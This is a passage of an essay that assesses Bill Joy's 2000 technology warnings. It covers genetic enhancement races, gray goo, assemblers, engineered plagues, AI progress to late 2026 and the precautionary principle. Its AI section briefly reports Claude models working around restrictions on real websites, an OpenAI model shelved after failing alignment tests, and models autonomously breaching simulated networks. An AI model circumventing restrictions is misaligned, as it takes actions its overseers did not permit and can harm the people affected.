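Lee Silver, a biologist at Princeton, had predicted a future in which wealthy families buy genetic advantages and become the "GenRich", while everybody else remains "GenPoor". McKibben thought that political equality could not survive this. He argued that democracy depends on the belief that people are equal, and that this belief would become absurd if some people's parents had bought them greater intelligence and better health from conception. When Brave mentioned that James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, saw germline engineering as protection against epidemics such as AIDS, McKibben called the idea a joke. He said that rich countries would not even pay for bed nets against malaria, let alone build fertility clinics across the developing world.

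Bailey denied that equality had ever rested on equal abilities. People already differ in strength and intelligence, he argued, and the law treats them alike because nearly all of them can tell right from wrong. He also expected the price of genetic engineering to fall until parents could buy the advantages that some children now get by luck, which would reduce inequality.

He was right about the principle, but the people with power could stop honouring it, and a large, heritable gap in ability would give them an excuse. Falling prices would help only if the product stayed roughly the same. If engineers kept improving it, poor families would always be buying an old version. Bailey's optimism is most plausible for traits like disease resistance, which a child either has or doesn't, and least plausible for advantages with no upper limit.

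### A race between two families

Even the children of the rich might lose, because children born later would have newer enhancements. In The New York Review of Books, the novelist Margaret Atwood compared each generation to people stuck on a lily pad a few hops behind the next. Chessa argued that employers would have little reason to keep older staff if people a few years younger were always smarter and faster. Silver himself accepted that individual choices could lead to a genetic race that nobody wins.

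An example shows how sensible parents could get into such a race. Two families each have one child, and the children are competing for a single place at a good college, worth 10 points to either family. If the children are equally able, each has an even chance, worth 5 points. If only one family buys an enhancement, its child's chance rises to 90 percent and the other child's falls to 10 percent. Enhancement takes away 3 points, which covers the money, the medical risk and any loss of meaning.

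| | Family B does not enhance | Family B enhances |
|---|---|---|
| **Family A does not enhance** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1, B gets 6 |
| **Family A enhances** | A gets 6, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Family A does not know what Family B will do. If B holds back, A gets 6 points by enhancing and 5 by holding back. If B enhances, A gets 2 points by enhancing and 1 by holding back. Enhancing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both families enhance, their children again have an even chance, and each family ends up with 2 points instead of the 5 it would have had if both had held back.

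The numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend on these exact ones. The enhancement has to cost less than the 4 points a family gains by improving its child's chances, and its other benefits have to be worth less than its cost. Height might meet both conditions. Being taller than the competition helps a basketball player, but if everyone grew by the same amount, the same people would make the team.

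Disease resistance is different. Suppose that it also costs 3 points, is worth 6 to the child who has it, and doesn't affect the college place. A family that buys it gets 8 points whatever its neighbours do. An unprotected neighbour might rise from 5 points to 6, because there is one fewer child to catch the disease from. If both families buy it, they get 8 each, so a ban would leave each of them 3 points worse off.

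Intelligence is partly a competitive advantage, like height, and partly useful in itself, like disease resistance. A clever child may take a place from somebody else, but may also grow up to invent a medicine. If the enhancement in the table brought each child an additional benefit worth more than 3 points, both families would be better off than if neither had bought it. Whether competition over intelligence would be harmful therefore depends on how much of the value of intelligence comes from being ahead of other people. Neither McKibben nor Bailey tried to measure this.

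Where the table does apply, it is a serious problem for Bailey's view that each family should decide for itself. Family A is free to refuse, but refusing leaves it with 1 point. The families need a way to hold back together. A ban would do this, as would a second college place or a tax of 2 points, which would exceed the gain from the enhancement. In *Posthuman Enough?*, the economist Richard Norgaard (2004) warned of the same problem among countries. They might enter a race to breed very intelligent people, or soldiers with no concern for themselves, that none would choose if all of them could agree to stay out.

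### Would life without death be empty?

McKibben knew he was unlikely to persuade many people to reject immortality, and compared the task to arguing against ice cream. Some of the people he wrote about wanted it very much. Max More, a leader of a group called the Extropians, had told a conference in 1999 that nature made people age and die just as they were beginning to acquire some wisdom. McKibben replied that moments matter because we have a limited number of them. If life had no end, he argued, there would be no right time to do anything, and people would lose their connection with the rest of nature, in which everything dies.

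Bailey pointed out that people could still choose to die if endless life proved unbearable, and that those who went on living would presumably have found a reason to. He added that medicine would extend lives gradually, giving people time to find out how they liked it. His argument is a little too simple, because someone can find life empty and still be afraid to end it. Bailey also doesn't account for the effect on younger people if the old never give up their jobs or their power.

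McKibben's argument about mortality is his weakest reason for stopping any research. Research on heart disease or dementia may add years to people's lives, and he had no objection to curing the sick. Nobody can identify which experiment would turn a longer life into an endless one. Even a person who never aged could die in an accident, so most of what McKibben valued about mortality might survive.

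### Three societies that turned something down

Enthusiasts often told McKibben that the technologies were inevitable. He answered with three examples of societies that had rejected something useful: China under the Ming dynasty, Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, and the Amish.

From 1405 to the early 1430s, the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions as far as Arabia and East Africa, with about 300 ships and nearly 30,000 people. The court then abandoned the voyages, and later rulers made it a capital offence to build a ship with more than two masts. McKibben admired a people that "turned its back on a promising technology". Bailey objected that the emperors, not the people, had made that decision, to keep control over their subjects.

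Bailey was right about who decided, though the rulers had other motives too. The voyages were expensive, the dynasty needed money to defend its northern border, and civil officials resented the court eunuchs who ran the fleet. The first decision to stop also didn't last. One emperor halted the voyages in 1424, but his successor sent out another expedition a few years later. After the government gave up its fleet, private merchants went on trading overseas illegally, and in 1567 the court legalised much of that trade.

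In Japan, McKibben wrote, the samurai turned against guns because they were crude and any peasant could use one. Bailey thought a warrior class would want to keep guns from peasants for that very reason. Both men exaggerated how far guns disappeared. The shoguns restricted gunmaking and ownership, but local lords kept arsenals and many farmers kept guns to keep wild boar and deer off their crops. The policy was closer to regulation than to relinquishment. It was also helped by more than two centuries with almost no war, during which the shoguns tightly controlled contact with foreigners.

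The Amish are a better precedent because they have no emperor or shogun. They judge each new technology by what it would do to their community. In *Lessons of Amish Hackers*, Kelly (2010) found that they distinguish between using a thing and owning it, so their way of life is less simple than it looks. Bailey thought they proved the opposite of what McKibben wanted, because they live as they wish, anyone can leave, and they don't stop their neighbours from buying cars. McKibben could likewise refuse to engineer his own children and let other parents choose.

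An Amish congregation makes rules for all its members, so Amish decisions are not quite as individual as Bailey suggested. But those rules don't bind outsiders, and McKibben wanted a law that would. The justification for such a law depends on the kind of competition shown in the table, where one family's choice makes another worse off. The Amish avoid much of that competition. Their children usually leave school after the eighth grade, so they are not trying to get into the good college, but few other parents would accept so little schooling.

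McKibben also had more democratic examples. Campaigners kept a dam out of the Grand Canyon, and in 1999 the United States government had the Edwards Dam in Maine demolished to make way for fish. These cases show that a free society can reject a technology in a particular place. But everyone can see a dam, whereas embryo engineering, Norgaard pointed out, could happen in thousands of small laboratories. He did not think this made a law useless. Societies forbid and punish murder even though it is also easy to commit.

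### Fukuyama and human nature

The political thinker Francis Fukuyama had published a similar warning, *Our Posthuman Future*, in 2002. McKibben argued mostly from experience, such as running or the death of a friend, while Fukuyama tried to identify something in human nature that deserves protection. According to Norgaard, Fukuyama's approach faces David Hume's objection that nobody can deduce how things ought to be from how they are. People are naturally cruel as well as kind, so anyone who wants to preserve human nature first has to decide which parts are worth keeping.

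Fukuyama answered that the ability to reason and argue about right and wrong is uniquely human and worth protecting, and that a division into GenRich and GenPoor could destroy it. Norgaard found this more thought-provoking than convincing. Still, it narrows the disagreement with Bailey, who also based equality on people's ability to tell right from wrong. Breeding soldiers without concern for others would damage that ability, which is a good argument for forbidding that particular use, but making a child somewhat cleverer would not obviously do so.

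Fukuyama also proposed a different remedy, a regulator that could allow treatment and restrict enhancement, along with outright bans on a few practices such as reproductive cloning. He therefore thought governments could enforce the line between treatment and enhancement, while McKibben expected that line to fail.

### McKibben on AI since 2023

In his 2019 book *Falter*, McKibben named AI and human genetic engineering as threats to humanity's existence. He returned to AI in March 2023, the day an open letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He supported the pause and wanted people to try to shut the technology down before it did deep damage. His reasons were largely those he gave in *Enough*, that people were already good enough, that their limits helped make them human, and that they could decide not to build something.

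McKibben also questioned the need to hurry. Supporters of AI often mention its success in predicting protein structures, which may speed up the search for drugs. He replied that scientists could do the same work without AI in a generation or two. He admitted that some people might die while they waited, but thought this was worth accepting to avoid a risk of extinction. This argument is separate from his one about meaning, and it depends on how large the risk is and whether a delay would reduce it.

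By October 2026, McKibben was putting the practical dangers first. In *A human environmentalism*, McKibben (2026) began with AI's pollution and electricity use, lost jobs and the possibility that it would kill most or all of humanity, and called these good reasons to pull the plug as far as people still could. He then turned to the loss of meaning. He compared his feelings about AI to those about climate change, which he fights mainly because of the damage, though the loss of meaning adds "a sadness beneath the fear". In 2003 he had ranked the loss of meaning above the practical dangers when he wrote about genetic engineering.

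McKibben deliberately chose a small main example, AI systems' imitations of *New Yorker* cartoons with the signatures of real cartoonists. He cared about the plagiarism and the lost income, but he cared more that AI was taking over a delightful human activity. He also quoted a joint letter from leading mathematicians, who worried that AI would produce results without the understanding that people used to gain by working towards them.

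The argument from effort fits AI better than it fits genetic engineering. An engineered runner still has to run the marathon, whereas someone who asks a machine for a cartoon doesn't have to draw one. McKibben made this point in 2023 by saying that a marathon runner could just drive a car if all that mattered were finishing quickly. But people still run marathons more than a century after the car was invented, and they can keep drawing cartoons and proving theorems for pleasure. Making a living from cartoons or theorems will be harder, and so will finding someone to pay for the years of training.

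## Have the feared dangers come closer since 2000?

Joy's argument depends on timing, because he wanted people to act in 2000 on dangers he expected within a few decades, while McKibben's argument about meaning would be just as good if the technologies took two hundred years to arrive. Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was likely by 2020 and an intelligent robot was possible by 2030. He gave no date for an engineered plague, but he wrote that the new accidents and abuses were "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups".

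Joy's forecast about assemblers has failed. His forecast about machine intelligence has proved far more accurate than most of his critics expected, although the intelligence came as software rather than robots. His forecast about a plague is the hardest to judge, because nobody has released one and the evidence that somebody could is mixed.

### Gray goo and the limits on copying

Drexler's best-known example of self-replication begins with one machine floating in a bottle of chemicals. As quoted in the book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he estimated that its parts would need fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as long as bacteria take under good conditions.

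If the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds, it doubles 36 times in ten hours, so one machine becomes 2^36, or about 69 billion. If they consist mostly of carbon, they together weigh little more than a milligram. If the chemicals in the bottle did not run out first, the machines would weigh more than a tonne in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two.

In April 2000, the month of Joy's essay, Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, published *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. Freitas (2000) imagined a machine of 70 million atoms that copies itself in 100 seconds. He calculated that, if nothing got in their way, its descendants would use up the carbon in every living thing on Earth in a little over two hours.

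Some of the obstacles he considered would not stop a determined attacker. Machines released in one place would take about a month to spread around the globe on the wind, but an attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut that to 40 minutes. The designs of the time also called for more sulphur than living things contain, which might make copying up to 41 times slower and so turn two hours into a few days.

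Energy and heat are more serious obstacles. Ordinary rock contains too little energy to run such machines, so they would have to get their energy mainly from plants, animals and microbes. They would also give off heat. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machine would release 100 megajoules, about five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. At that rate, converting the world's 5 × 10^15 kilograms of living matter would release 5 × 10^23 joules.

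The Earth can only get rid of this heat by radiating it into space, which it does faster when it is warmer. If it were 4°C warmer, it would radiate about 10^16 watts more. At that rate, getting rid of the heat would take 5 × 10^7 seconds, or roughly 20 months. Machines that worked much faster would heat their surroundings enough to boil or burn their own food.

This estimate may be too generous. By Freitas's own figures, living matter contains only about 10^23 joules, which the Earth could radiate in about four months at the same temperature. Either way, growth would slow long before the machines had converted all living matter. In another of his examples, the machines hold the average temperature at 27°C. They reach the heat limit after converting only 0.001 percent of living matter, and then take about seven months to complete the last 17 doublings.

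Machines that consumed living matter could avoid detection by working slowly, but they would still have to consume it faster than it regrew. Freitas estimated that threshold at somewhere between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's living matter each year. He concluded that careful monitoring would reveal every scenario he examined, including one that began on the sea floor, early enough for people to respond.

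Freitas's conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that the machines waste a lot of energy. Drexler had suggested that a very efficient process might release a thousandth as much heat, in which case the final doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water the machines needed, but Freitas knew of no design that could do this. The second is that defenders would have nanotechnology as advanced as the attacker's. Without it, they might detect gray goo early but have no way to destroy it.

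Freitas gave a better answer to Joy's fear that gray goo might start with "a simple laboratory accident". He argued that a machine able to digest every kind of living matter would be so difficult to design that it was very unlikely to appear by mistake. In the near term, he was more worried about a simpler machine that ate one uniform material, such as tyre rubber or road tar, and would be spread by traffic.

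### Could anyone build an assembler?

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought gray goo would never be a danger because assemblers were impossible. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that there was no room for them. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom clings to a finger and won't come off where it should.

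Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced the letters in which the two men argued about assemblers. Drexler wanted to hold a reactive molecule in the right position and let it react by ordinary chemistry. Its atoms are already bonded to their neighbours, so they don't need separate fingers. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machinery, work without fingers.

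Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes, Drexler's example, work in water, and that nothing that works that way can make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. An assembler that worked in water would have many of the limits of a living thing, and if it worked dry, Drexler had to explain a kind of chemistry that nobody knew how to do. Drexler answered by describing a factory with computers and conveyors. Smalley complained that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that would work reliably probably made up "a very, very short list".

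Smalley also worried that fear of nanobots would reduce public support for nanotechnology. Drexler thought his own warnings were a reason for the United States and its allies to do more research, and he compared failing to develop molecular manufacturing to unilateral disarmament.

Smalley was wrong if he meant that mechanical force could never control a reaction between chosen atoms. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert et al., 2026) describes how a team at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, did this. Its co-authors include Freitas and Merkle, the designer of the broadcast architecture.

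The team stood specially designed molecules upright on a silicon surface, each with a pair of carbon atoms at the top. They cooled the apparatus to 4 degrees above absolute zero and prepared two reactive sites on a second piece of silicon above. They then switched off the voltage and brought the surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon pair bonded to the sites. When they pulled the surfaces apart, the pair stayed attached to the second piece.

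This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. The team arranged nine pairs in an X and made a chain of four carbon atoms by adding a second pair to one already in place. The success rate fell to 84 percent in the last and hardest step of a longer sequence. A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), reports the use of similar methods to remove atoms as well as add them. One redesigned tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, according to *Mechanosynthesis*, a cryonics newsletter article sympathetic to Drexler.

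This is still a long way from an assembler. The longest carbon chain the company has reported has four atoms. At a success rate of 93 percent per step, fewer than one in a thousand 100-step sequences would finish without an error, although the researchers can inspect their work and have corrected at least one mistake. Drexler's replicator would place a million atoms a second. At one atom a second, placing a billion atoms would take more than 30 years, and the Ottawa team works more slowly than that because it stops to take a picture after each small movement. Its microscope also does not make copies of itself, as a replicator would.

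*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024), a student's assessment of Drexler's technical book, lists the steps towards this kind of manufacturing in order: controlled reactions, three-dimensional structures, motors, assemblers and finally an object large enough to see. Rintamaki found only a handful of relevant experiments and no motor that anyone had built mechanically. The Ottawa work has made real progress on controlled reactions and has begun on structures.

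The breakthrough Joy expected within 20 years had not happened by 2020. Molecular electronics did not make the large profits he was counting on either, because chipmakers kept making smaller silicon transistors. If somebody eventually builds an assembler, historians may decide that the breakthrough came in Ottawa a few years after 2020, but it is impossible to know yet.

Even a working assembler would not have to resemble gray goo. In 2004 Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that useful manufacturing needs no free-living replicators. A desktop factory could have its machines fixed in place and depend on people for its energy and materials. It could make the parts for another factory, but it could not escape and consume a forest. A machine that finds its own energy and materials would be harder to design and less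 efficient.

This is a good answer to Joy's fear of an accident, since a manufacturer would have no reason to build the dangerous kind. It does not cover someone who wants to build a weapon. That danger depends on how hard such a machine is to make, and experiments so far suggest it is very hard.

### Engineered plagues

The problem Smalley raised does not apply to genetics, because replicators already exist in nature. Since 2000, scientists have rebuilt several viruses from their published genetic sequences. American researchers did it with polio in 2002, and others reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus in 2005. Canadian researchers announced in 2017 that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox. In early 2020, a Swiss team made the COVID-19 virus about a month after Chinese scientists published its sequence.

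The price of made-to-order genes has also fallen, from around ten dollars a letter in 2000 to less than ten cents by the early 2020s, though many suppliers screen their orders. Biologists have also begun to worry about organisms that do not yet exist, such as mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life.

All of this supports Joy's prediction that more people would be able to obtain dangerous designs. His claim that knowledge alone would be enough is more doubtful, because professional virologists in equipped laboratories rebuilt these viruses. The FBI concluded that one man sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, but he was an army scientist who had worked on anthrax for years, and anthrax does not spread from person to person.

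AI could make this kind of expertise less scarce, and in some respects it already has. In the Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about practical laboratory problems in their own specialities. The next month, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons.

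Getting advice from an AI model is different from having the skill to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in early 2026, described a trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

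This experiment is the best evidence against Joy's view that knowledge is enough, because nearly all the participants had plenty of information and still failed. But they had only eight weeks and used models from mid-2025. Much more capable models are now available, so the same experiment might have a different result today.

Joy feared accidents as well as attacks. The World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years, and scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether it began with a laboratory accident. If it did, Joy was right about an accidental plague, though not necessarily an engineered one. His forecast of deliberate attacks is about half right. More people can design or order dangerous things than in 2000, but there is no good evidence that a small group without experts could start a plague.

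### Machine intelligence in late 2026

Joy's forecast of computers a million times as powerful as those of 2000 has roughly come true in terms of raw speed. A good personal computer in 2000 could do a few billion calculations a second. The best AI chips now do several million billion, though with less precise numbers and at a much higher price.

Joy's date was good, but faster hardware was only part of the reason. The intelligence came from using that speed to learn from very large amounts of data, along with better methods. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that improved algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do.

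AI systems now do some things that very few people can. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the main open problems in theoretical computer science. AI systems also do a growing share of ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent did so on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model in November 2026.

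AI models' abilities remain uneven. The research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models relied too much on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

Government testers have found abilities that Joy would have considered dangerous. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access. Still, in April the best model had only just managed to beat the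 institute's small, weakly defended network.

Accidents have happened too. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, usually by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. The company judged the harm minimal. This was a very small example of what Joy had told Walker he feared most, an ordinary business venture with a result nobody had foreseen.

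No robot can yet build copies of itself without people and factories, though Joy had expected self-copying to be a small step. An AI model is much easier to copy, because anyone with access to its files can do it. Improving the copies is harder, but AI is beginning to help with that. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably produce an avalanche of advances in the basic training of models as soon as 2027.

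### How quickly does dangerous ability spread?

Joy claimed that the new technologies need no large facilities or rare materials. This is wrong about making the best AI models but largely right about using them. Leading companies train their models on scarce chips in enormous data centres, which no disturbed individual could build. But some companies publish the finished model for anyone to download. People can then copy it, rent computers to run it and remove its safeguards, and the company cannot withdraw the copies.

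The best downloadable AI models are only months behind the best closed ones. In December 2026, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best closed models available to the public by about three months. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six. Epoch AI had estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

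If that gap holds, by about the middle of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as good at breaking into networks as GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap is an average over many tests, so a particular ability may take more or less time to spread. It is longer when measured from the stronger models that the leading companies have not released. Still, Joy's prediction about the spread of dangerous ability has held up better for AI than for nanotechnology or genetics. A downloaded model can carry out much of a computer attack itself, whereas a person with the sequence of a virus still has to do the laboratory work.

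### Did Joy leave society out?

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, who studied the social side of technology at Berkeley, wrote one of the earliest replies to Joy, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accused him of tunnel vision. They said he predicted the technology's course as if nobody would respond to it, and counted "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as though every step after the first were easy.

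Brown and Duguid (2001) expanded the argument a year later in *Don't Count Society Out*. They recalled that experts in 1974 had expected the United States to have 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century. It had about 100, because technical problems, protests, regulators and rival industries had got in the way. They also cited Thomas Malthus, whose reasoning implied that the population would grow 256-fold by 2000 while food production grew only ninefold. The population grew about sixfold, and food production kept up.

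Brown and Duguid did not deny that self-replicating things could be dangerous, but they argued that any replicator depends on its surroundings, which people can change. People slow diseases with sanitation and quarantine, and they distribute fixes for computer viruses over the same networks that spread the viruses. A warning like Joy's can also help by prompting people to prevent the harm it predicts.

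This last point makes their argument hard to test. If a danger never arrives, the forecast may have been wrong or the warning may have worked. Both explanations are partly true of nanotechnology. No law stopped anyone from trying to build an assembler, and the chemistry was very difficult. But Rintamaki thought that fear of gray goo had helped provoke Smalley's attack, and that Drexler's programme then lost money and scientific respect. If so, Joy contributed to a partial relinquishment that nobody had to enforce. Brown and Duguid correctly expected useful nanoscale machines of this kind to be decades away.

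Genetics supports Brown and Duguid less clearly. Their main evidence was the backlash against genetically modified food, which had forced large companies to retreat in Europe and elsewhere. The backlash lasted in Europe, but farmers in the Americas kept planting the crops. It also did little to slow the technology Joy was most worried about, because shoppers can refuse to buy modified maize but rarely buy synthetic DNA. Covid-19 supports their argument better, because companies used the virus's published genetic sequence to develop vaccines in less than a year, although many people died before the vaccines arrived.

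Brown and Duguid had warned against extrapolating from rapid progress, but they wrongly assumed that slow progress in machine intelligence would continue. They wrote that robots could not learn "in any significant way" and that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language or common sense of a five-year-old. They cited a conference in 2000 at which robotics experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people at zero out of five. They also thought artificial life would remain mostly a metaphor until it could do things like enter a debate, take a class or pass a law, and AI models can now debate very well.

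Their point about society might still hold for AI, because a powerful technology can provoke strong resistance. But institutions have less time to respond than they had with nuclear power, where a single plant took years to build. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Two months later, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra.

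## Must research wait until a technology is shown to be safe?

Brown and Duguid trusted people to deal with a technology's dangers as they appeared. The ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that campaigns on technology, poverty and corporate power, wanted governments to examine the dangers first. According to Scientific American's *Nanotech*, it was among the groups that had raised the alarm over genetically modified food. In 2002 it demanded a moratorium on parts of nanotechnology. Its campaign is a good test of the precautionary argument for a halt because it covered both particles already on sale and assemblers, which nobody had built.

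### What was to stop, and until when?

In July 2002, ETC Group (2002) first asked the heads of state about to meet at a summit in Johannesburg to stop the commercial production of new nanomaterials. In January 2003 it repeated the demand and extended it to molecular manufacturing, the building of products by assemblers. ETC Group's *No Small Matter II* (2003), published that April, extended the demand to laboratories. Greenpeace asked for much less (Greenpeace UK, *Nanotechnology*, 2003).

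| Who asked | What would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| ETC Group, January 2003 | Commercial production of new nanomaterials | No end stated, but governments would begin a worldwide evaluation |
| ETC Group, January 2003 | Molecular manufacturing, even in the laboratory | Society broadly understands it and has assessed it |
| ETC Group, April 2003 | Laboratory use of synthetic nanoparticles | Governments adopt "best practices" for laboratories |
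| Greenpeace UK, October 2003 | Release of nanoparticles into the environment | There is clear evidence that it is safe |

The laboratory halt could have ended the soonest, although it sounds the most drastic. The ETC Group wanted scientists to meet immediately and agree on rules to protect laboratory workers, and it wrote that the moratorium "need not be long-lasting". Critics answered that nobody could test nanoparticles for safety if laboratories couldn't use them. This is a serious objection to a long halt, but a halt of a few months would only have delayed the tests. The condition for allowing molecular manufacturing was much worse, because nobody could say when society had understood it well enough, so in practice the condition would probably have amounted to a ban.

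Some of ETC's opponents, like some of Joy's, responded to a broader demand than the one actually made. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003) condemned a halt to all nanotechnology research, which ETC had not requested. Bailey, in Reason's *The Smaller the Better*, reported that ETC wanted a five-year halt to commercial nanomaterials, though ETC's January recommendations and April paper gave no number of years.

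Greenpeace took no position on nanotechnology as a whole and hoped it might produce cheap solar cells. Its chief scientist in Britain, Douglas Parr, said in Semiconductor Digest's *Without a reality check, claims of nanotech's benefits are a con* (2003) that he wanted a moratorium, not a ban. He thought manufacturers should supply evidence that a particle was harmless before making it on a commercial scale, but he did not ask for proof, "because that's impossible".

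### A world body to accept or reject inventions

ETC Group also wanted a permanent system for judging new technologies. In *The Strategy for Converging Technologies* (2003), it proposed that governments negotiate an International Convention for the Evaluation of New Technologies (ICENT) through the United Nations, so that the world could "track, evaluate and accept or reject new technologies and their products". It had the whole American programme of converging technologies in mind. Besides safety, evaluators would consider who would own a technology, who would lose work because of it and whether there was a better way to achieve the same goal.

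Reason reported that committees of the European Parliament and of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had called for such a convention, but governments never created one. When Bailey asked how the inventor of the electric motor would have fared, ETC's director, Pat Mooney, said a discussion about electricity would have been good, and that someone might have pointed out it would be "hell on horses". Bailey replied that experts have a poor record of predicting how technologies will affect society.

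The ETC Group's own account of technology supports Bailey here. Its first "law" is that people need a full generation to understand what a new technology will do. If so, the evaluators would have to accept or reject each invention about 25 years before anyone understood it. They could more easily judge whether a particular powder damages the lungs, but ETC wanted them to judge much more than that.

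### The weak principle and the strong one

All these demands rest on the precautionary principle, but people use that name for two very different rules. Under the weak rule, a lack of proof that something is harmful does not justify inaction. Governments adopted a version of it in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The strong rule forbids an activity until it is proven safe. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, written by a group of scientists and campaigners, came close to this rule by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

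The ETC Group combined the two rules. It wrote that governments should prevent harm even before scientists are certain of it, which is the weak rule, and that the proponent of a new technology bears the burden of proof, which is the strong one. Someone can accept the weak rule without accepting the strong one. The weak rule also doesn't specify what action to take. A government worried about nanoparticles could satisfy it by requiring masks, paying for research or ordering a moratorium.

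Taken literally, the strong rule requires proof of safety, which no experiment can provide. If 50 rats breathe a powder for two years and none develops a tumour, the experiment shows, at the usual standard of 95 percent confidence, only that the risk per rat is below about 6 percent. If the true risk were 5.8 percent, the chance of seeing no tumours would be 0.942 to the power of 50, or about 5 percent. Showing that the risk is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 rats, and the result would still apply only to rats. Parr avoided this problem by asking for evidence rather than proof, but then somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough, as regulators do with medicines.

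A deeper objection is that the strong rule can forbid every available choice. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed this objection in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. Chemistry World reported an example from the Swiss nanotechnologist Harry Heinzelmann, who asked Parr how the environmental risks of nanoparticles in sunscreen compared with the protection against skin cancer. A regulator allowed to choose only options proved safe could not approve the sunscreen, because its particles might get through damaged skin. She could not refuse it either, because people who dislike the thick white kind may go without and get cancer.

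Defenders of the strong rule can say that it applies only to new things, so refusing a new product is always allowed. That removes the contradiction, but the regulator then ignores any harm the product would have prevented. Bailey summarised the precautionary principle as "never do anything for the first time", which is unfair to the weak rule but nearly accurate for this version of the strong rule.

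A better reply is to apply the strong rule only to catastrophic or irreversible harm. Sunstein himself proposed something like this. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner suggested in 2006 that people should choose the course whose worst outcome is least bad only if they have no reliable probabilities, would lose little by giving up the possible gains, and face unacceptable outcomes otherwise. Under the narrower rule, sunscreen would get ordinary regulation, because a company can withdraw it from sale. Nanoparticles in soil or groundwater would get stricter treatment, because nobody knows how to recover them.

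The narrower rule is still hard to apply when people fear a catastrophe either way. Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, told Bailey that a moratorium would leave the "bad guys" to develop molecular manufacturing first. If she was right, both developing it and refusing to develop it could end in disaster. The philosopher Neil Manson had made the general point in 2002 that, with enough imagination, anyone can describe a way for the precaution itself to end in catastrophe. The rule therefore needs a test of which catastrophes are realistic enough to count, and people would have to argue about evidence again to apply it.

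### What Britain's academies recommended

In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. A year later the two academies concluded that, with the right regulation and research, there was "no case for the moratorium". They saw little danger in particles fixed inside another material, such as the plastic of a car part. Almost all their concern was about free particles and nanotubes, which few people at the time encountered outside certain workplaces and a small number of cosmetics.

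Their 21 recommendations mostly dealt with those exposures. They wanted regulators to treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance, since tests on a coarser powder cannot show that the fine one is safe. Factories and laboratories would handle nanoparticles as if they were hazardous and try to keep them out of waste. A scientific committee would assess nanoparticles before companies put them in consumer products, and product labels would list the particles.

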